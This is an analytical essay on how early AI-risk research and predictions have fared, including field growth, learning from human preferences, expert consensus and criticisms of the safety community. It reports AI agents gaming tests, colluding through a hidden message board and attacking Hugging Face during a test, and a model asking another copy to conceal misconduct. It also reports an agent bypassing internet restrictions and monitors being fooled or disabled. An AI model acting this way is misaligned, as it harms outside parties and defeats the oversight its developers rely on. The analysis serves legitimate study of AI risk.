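The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of the letter's signatories from the day of publication. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are weak evidence of opinion among employees, because people who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter. The letter's ambiguous wording also helped to attract signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate.

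### How big is the field?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40 per cent a year, but some of the increase comes from adding organisations he had previously missed. He guesses the size of each team from its website, staff profiles and publications. One reader inferred from his past revisions that he might still be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent.

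Broader definitions of AI safety research give much larger numbers. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a Georgetown University data project, counts about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. This includes work on gender bias and algorithmic fairness, much of which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. ETO's *AI safety*, which uses a similarly broad count, reports that output grew by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States between 2019 and 2024, though the United States still produced more articles over the period.

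Mainstream venues have become much more receptive to AI safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that safety's share of accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 370 in 2024. The largest category is interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, which also attracts people who are simply curious about the subject.

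It is hard to say how much of this growth the early institutes caused. Muehlhauser studied new fields, chosen partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016, and found that some grew through deliberate organising and others because of outside events. McAleese's data show slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth afterwards, and policy work accelerated around 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests that better AI attracted more people than any fellowship or workshop did. But as with bioethics, the people who had started early already had institutions and a research agenda when demand came.

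### Early claims and later evidence

| Early claim | Evidence by 2026 | How the claim has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will exploit badly specified goals | AI models find loopholes in tests and use them | Well |
| Machines will take harmful steps that nobody requested | AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during a test | Well for short tasks, uncertain for long-term ambitions |
| People can teach machines goals that are hard to write down | Companies routinely train models on human judgements | Well, though models also learn to flatter |
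| Machines will improve themselves faster and faster | AI writes much of the code at leading companies, but people still direct the research | Undecided |
| One small or secret project will suddenly leap ahead | Several large companies have improved their models step by step | Badly so far |
| Developers will keep advanced AI isolated, and the danger will begin if it escapes | Companies connected AI agents to the internet as soon as they were useful | Badly |

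Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals has the most support. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

METR (2026) found a larger example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of doing the work. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

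| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, though it notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. Early writers worried about what would happen when people gave a machine the wrong goal, but they did not foresee that this problem would also make the machine's abilities hard to measure.

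The evidence on unrequested harm is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact through a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported in July that the aim was to steal the test's answers. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

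On either account, the attack was a way to get a better result on the assigned test. That supports half of Bostrom's argument, that a system may do serious harm while pursuing a harmless goal. It is weaker evidence that such systems will seek lasting power. A month before the attack, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when tasks were hard. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

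### Learning from human preferences

The most widely used product of early safety research is a training method. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices. If clips A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

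e^(*r*_A) ÷ (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the person should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The figure then practised whatever movements earned high scores, and the person compared more clips. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, which became standard across the industry.

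Training on human feedback rewards a system for pleasing its judges, which is not quite the same as doing what they want. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Christiano and his colleagues made systems much better at following instructions, but Wiener's problem now arose in the judgement of the people giving feedback instead of in the written goal.

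### What early writers missed

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought a small team might use a few deep insights to build a system that quickly overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected gradual progress across many organisations, each borrowing from the others. So far Hanson has been closer. Several companies have built models of similar ability, mostly by using more data and computing power, and hundreds of millions of people have watched them improve. Yudkowsky could still prove right about a later stage, as "Pacing the Frontier" warns that progress could accelerate suddenly once AI automates AI research. Companies also use some models internally before the public knows about them, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype.

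Hardly anyone expected the most capable systems to be programs trained to continue human text. Much early writing described an agent that started with a precise goal and knew little about people. Language models learn a lot about human values from text, and in 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that this counted against MIRI's older claims about how hard values are to specify. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a superintelligent system to understand human values but had doubted that it would care about them. Both readings have some support in the older texts because people had stated the claims loosely.

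Language models also brought an advantage that early writers had not planned for. METR's June report found that the most advanced models rely on written reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets people monitor that reasoning for signs of misconduct. Monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, though the systems varied in quality and models could sometimes fool or disable them.

Most of MIRI's early technical work concerned idealised agents and had little to do with today's models. McAleese dates the end of its technical research to 2024, when the institute turned to advocacy. This fits Ord's guess that specific research done very early would lose most of its value. The mathematics may still be useful for later systems, but nobody has shown that it made today's models safer.

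### Did the predictions help?

A successful prediction is impressive only if the alternatives predicted something else. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that current training methods will eventually produce AI that escapes human control. The theory predicts with 95 per cent confidence that models will cheat on tests. If the rival theory, that cheating is an ordinary bug, predicts it with 80 per cent confidence, then seeing models cheat should raise the 20 per cent only to

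(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 23 per cent.

If cheating had only a 20 per cent chance under the rival view, the result would be 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the first case is probably more realistic, because programmers had seen systems exploit their instructions long before anyone founded an institute to study AI risk. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for moving quickly, and some evolved to grow tall and fall over. Reports of cheating are therefore good reason to believe the problem is real, but they should not make people much more confident of a catastrophe.

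Selective memory is as much of a problem with early claims about AI risk as with famous warnings about other risks. The six claims in the table were selected from hundreds, and nobody seems to have compiled and scored a full list that includes the sceptics' predictions. So we can say that some early claims were right, but not how reliable the people who made them were.

A correct prediction helps only if someone acts on it and nobody else would have done the same work in time. In early work on AI risk, the best candidate for meeting this test is learning from human preferences. Worry about advanced AI led several researchers to work on the 2017 paper. But other researchers had already trained programs on human feedback, including Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a member of the sceptical 2009 panel. Companies that wanted to sell language models also had strong reasons to make them follow instructions.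 Early safety research probably brought the method forward by a few years, but others would likely have found it anyway.

The case for early work on interpretability and testing dangerous abilities is somewhat stronger, because companies had less to gain from it. Independent testers such as METR also need time to develop methods and earn access to companies' models. Their work did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face detected and contained itself. But outsiders could examine the attack within weeks because they already had the right experience.

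### Where do experts agree?

Many AI researchers now worry about AI risk, although most do not expect a catastrophe. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, so the sample may lean towards people who care about the subject.

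Some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21 per cent of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Experts who don't know the argument can't have rejected it, though people who do know it still disagree.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's climate reports. The 2026 edition, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that models had become more likely to recognise tests and find loopholes in them. Opinions still differ widely on how likely loss of control is. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which draws on the report's first edition,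 explains that scams, privacy violations and several other harms are already happening, while the evidence on loss of control is only partial, so experts extrapolate from it in different ways.

Researchers also lack a settled procedure for reaching agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies several institutions that gather or summarise evidence but none that turns it into consensus. It proposes that NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, do this using lessons from the IPCC. The field's pace is another difficulty. Bengio's team published an interim update in October 2025, nine months after its first report, because the field was moving too fast for annual reports to keep up, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

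The main dissent concerns how much weight to give risks that are still speculative. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their argument and also objects to treating "speculative" risks as a separate, lower-priority category. In 2026, agents did serious harm that nobody had asked for, which makes that category harder to defend. But the harm happened during an AI company's test, so it is little evidence of how quickly hospitals or power stations will adopt agents.

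### Can science agree in time?

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, argued in 2026 that science is slow for good reasons. She compared science to a court. A judge excludes rumours and the fact that a defendant looks shifty, even though a perfect reasoner would give them some weight. Scientists likewise exclude evidence that might persuade a thoughtful individual, because they want to establish facts that people with very different starting beliefs can accept. Rules such as announcing a study's design in advance also protect against bias better than trusting researchers to be virtuous.

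Cotra thinks that if governments stopped demanding scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines and adopt other bad policies than to regulate AI carefully. She is therefore more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on guesses about extinction than most people who share her worries about AI are.

But she also thinks these cautious standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools of early 2025 made them slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid having to do their usual tasks without AI, so the experiment stopped working before it could measure the change.

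Cotra still thinks that a consensus could form in time, partly because the danger has arrived gradually. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Now they can study agents that run unsupervised on the internet, along with thousands of public examples of AI lying and cheating. She also observes that more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously with each new model. Because AI improves so quickly, the kind of evidence that took decades to accumulate on tobacco or climate might accumulate in years. She does not expect it to be as solid, but she thinks it could justify serious technical standards.

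Her argument is strongest for claims about present systems. Researchers can test within days whether a new model cheats, whereas it took sixty years for anyone to measure carbon dioxide well enough to answer Arrhenius's critics. Her argument is weaker for claims about later systems, which may behave differently from those already studied. But governments don't need to wait for consensus to require companies to report incidents and admit outside testers, just as judges require less evidence for a search warrant than for a conviction.

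Future evidence may fit both optimistic and pessimistic views. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice worse. If the next models cheat much less, optimists will conclude that developers have solved the problem, while pessimists will suspect that the models have learned to hide their cheating. METR says it would worry more in that case, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. It believes the usual pre-release tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

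## What has early attention to AI risk cost?

Critics of early work on AI risk say that, besides wasting money, it drew attention away from people AI already harms, encouraged the companies that build AI, gave a small group too much influence and helped those companies advertise. The evidence is stronger for some of these four charges than for others.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

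Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* partly answered, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

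Four AI researchers, one of them a vice-president at Google, made a fuller case in the magazine *Noema* the same year. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that AI could conceivably cause extinction but thought it very unlikely. They argued that an AI could not do without people until mines, power stations and chip factories were fully automated, and that people could intervene at each step towards this. They also argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can consider only so many risks. Nordmann had made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 2007. Richards and colleagues added that remedies for different risks can conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make models less transparent and protect monopolies.

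They would let some research on extinction continue and objected only to making it a global priority. They compared it to asteroid impacts, on which people sensibly spend little. But the asteroid surveys are a good argument for starting early, because they were cheap and eventually showed that most of the feared danger did not exist.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk changes what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood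 of those harms and their impact.

| Average change in rating after reading about existential risk | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

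If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

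*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this study as proof that the distraction charge is simply untrue. That goes too far, because Richards and colleagues thought other things were scarce besides public worry. Participants can rate every harm highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage, and the participants were not ministers or grant committees.

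The evidence about research and legislation is less direct. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. Together these are about 6 per cent of the total, so safety research could grow a great deal without taking anyone from ethics, although the two may still compete for the same grants. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both biased hiring software and large-scale risks from the most capable models, so one law can deal with both kinds of harm. But nobody knows what the Act would contain if the public had never heard warnings about extinction.

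A common reply to the distraction charge is that present and future harms have the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give this some support. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found that both sets addressed opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They also found that safety papers had become more like ethics papers over the years, though AI writing tools may have made all papers sound alike. The reply is convincing for remedies such as outside testing, which can reveal both bias and deception, but it fails for the open release of models, where reducing present harms can conflict with preventing future ones.

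Some campaigners complain instead that warnings of extinction don't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public worries more when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who warned of extinction wasted some of their effort but probably did not take much attention from anyone else.

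### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Szilard's career is an uncomfortable precedent for early attention to AI risk. Because he feared a German atomic bomb, he helped draft Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support research on chain reactions. The United States went on to build the bomb, although Germany never came close to having one.

Some founders of AI companies have described similar reasoning. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a profit-making business, Elon Musk testified that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He said that a dispute with Google's co-founder Larry Page had spurred him to help start OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had by then warned for years against building AGI, had done more than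 anyone to accelerate it. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows how closely safety research and AI development overlap. John Schulman had helped found OpenAI the year before he co-wrote the paper with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

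OpenAI soon needed as much money as the companies it was meant to balance. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury it had created a profit-making arm in 2019 to buy computing power and keep up with DeepMind. Altman testified that he had no other way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A second safety-minded developer may therefore have sped up the race, whatever its founders intended.

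But testimony in a lawsuit is weak evidence of motive. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer argued that he had sued only because he failed to get control. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Altman's post was at least partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense.

Whether or not OpenAI's founders were sincere in their concern about AI risk, nobody knows how much they sped up AI development. Google invented the transformer, and Google, Meta and several Chinese companies all had commercial reasons to build large models. OpenAI may have brought the AI boom forward by several years or only by months.

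A small acceleration could still outweigh a lot of early research. Suppose 50 people worked on AI risk for ten years before the boom, for a total of 500 person-years. By McAleese's estimate, the field had about 1,100 people in 2025. If the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by just one year, the field would lose at least 1,100 person-years, more than twice the early total. But many of those 1,100 people might be doing something else if the first 50 had not built a field for them to join. The net effect depends on how fast AI would have developed and how many people would have studied its risks without the warnings, neither of which anyone can observe.

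### A small, close community

Cremer and Kemp, who studied existential risk at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, wrote some of the sharpest criticism of their colleagues. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of a paper they released in 2021, they trace the field's dominant approach to three beliefs. Transhumanists value the prospect of enhanced successors to human beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermists hold that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future.

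Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these beliefs shaped the field's basic terms. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

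Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's methods. Researchers often ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone, which favours hazards with a complete account of how that would happen. They may then rank AI above climate change, for which there is far more evidence. Disaster specialists instead study how a hazard combines with people's exposure and vulnerability to it.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, and that almost any moral theory gives reasons to avoid extinction. Research on whether AI could escape human control therefore doesn't depend on the three beliefs, although they may affect how much money it gets and which remedies its supporters prefer. Cremer and Kemp complained, for example, that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommended research on safe AGI instead of delaying AI. That complaint applies less to the field now, since MIRI has turned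 to advocacy and more than a thousand AI workers have asked for tools to slow development.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. Online forums and career advice attract students, who learn the community's methods and assumptions from its forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the same ideas reach governments from several sources. Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it appears if the people involved learned from the same forums.

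The community also depends on a few donors. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into it through a fund that dissolved when his company went bankrupt. The publication Transformer reports that another funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has still criticised the field.

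A close community can mistake its hopes or fears for results. Researchers quoted in Transformer compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which confirmation bias misled scientists. These critics take scheming seriously and want more careful experiments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, responded to complaints about the lack of peer review by saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. That is a good reason to publish quickly, but researchers could still ask outsiders to check the work afterwards.

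Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among safety and ethics researchers stay within one group or the other. If people chose their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half. The separation is real, but the figure probably exaggerates it. Taken separately, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own group. These shares produce an overall figure of 83.1 per cent only if every remaining collaboration was directly between safety and ethics researchers. Yet 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers were "mixed" and belonged to neither group. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these people out of the calculation or assigned them to a side.

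Part of the dispute is about the name "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the simplest definition of the field would include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Ethics researchers would then be part of the field, but many safety researchers and organisations do not describe their work that way.

### Warnings as advertising

Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful. Transformer contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied that their products were dangerous. AI companies admit the danger, then argue that they must build a safe version before somebody less careful builds a dangerous one. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website fast.ai, argued that the executives who had signed that year's statement on extinction should shut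 down their data centres at once if they believed that their current or next systems might kill everyone.

In 2026 some companies did stop work, but only temporarily. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer. It paused training again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and a company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to give up that release.

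These decisions are still weak evidence that the earlier warnings were sincere. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and any company has legal and commercial reasons to hold back a product that breaks into other people's computers. Caution did not obviously hurt OpenAI's valuation either. One day after the news of the shelved model, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic's record is also mixed. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. But in February it had dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

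Critics also say that leading companies warn of catastrophe because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would take 25 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $20 million, but 0.025 per cent from one that earns $20 billion. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large companies have also sometimes opposed such rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

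The commercial charge is therefore plausible for particular statements and rules, but it doesn't explain everything the companies have done. It also has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face happened whatever OpenAI had hoped to gain from its earlier warnings.

### Which costs come from the research itself?

The distraction and advertising come mainly from publicity, particularly when it claims more than the evidence supports, as it did with molecular nanotechnology. A few researchers quietly testing whether AI systems deceive people would have taken little of anyone's attention and given companies little to boast about. Price's low threshold for taking a danger seriously is a reason to study that danger, but it does not show that a public campaign about extinction is the best use of the results.

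The field is narrow mostly because of how it was funded. Transformer notes that American government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so researchers turned to donors who already worried about transformative AI. Starting early made this more likely, because a marginal topic has few funders. But once the field had money, its donors could have paid sceptics and outside reviewers to check the work without delaying it.

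Acceleration is the hardest of the four to separate from research. Learning from human preferences made AI systems safer to use and much easier to sell. Work on detecting dangerous behaviour carries less risk of acceleration. But much of the acceleration the founders describe came from persuasion. They had heard that AGI might be possible and dangerous, and they decided to build it before somebody else did.
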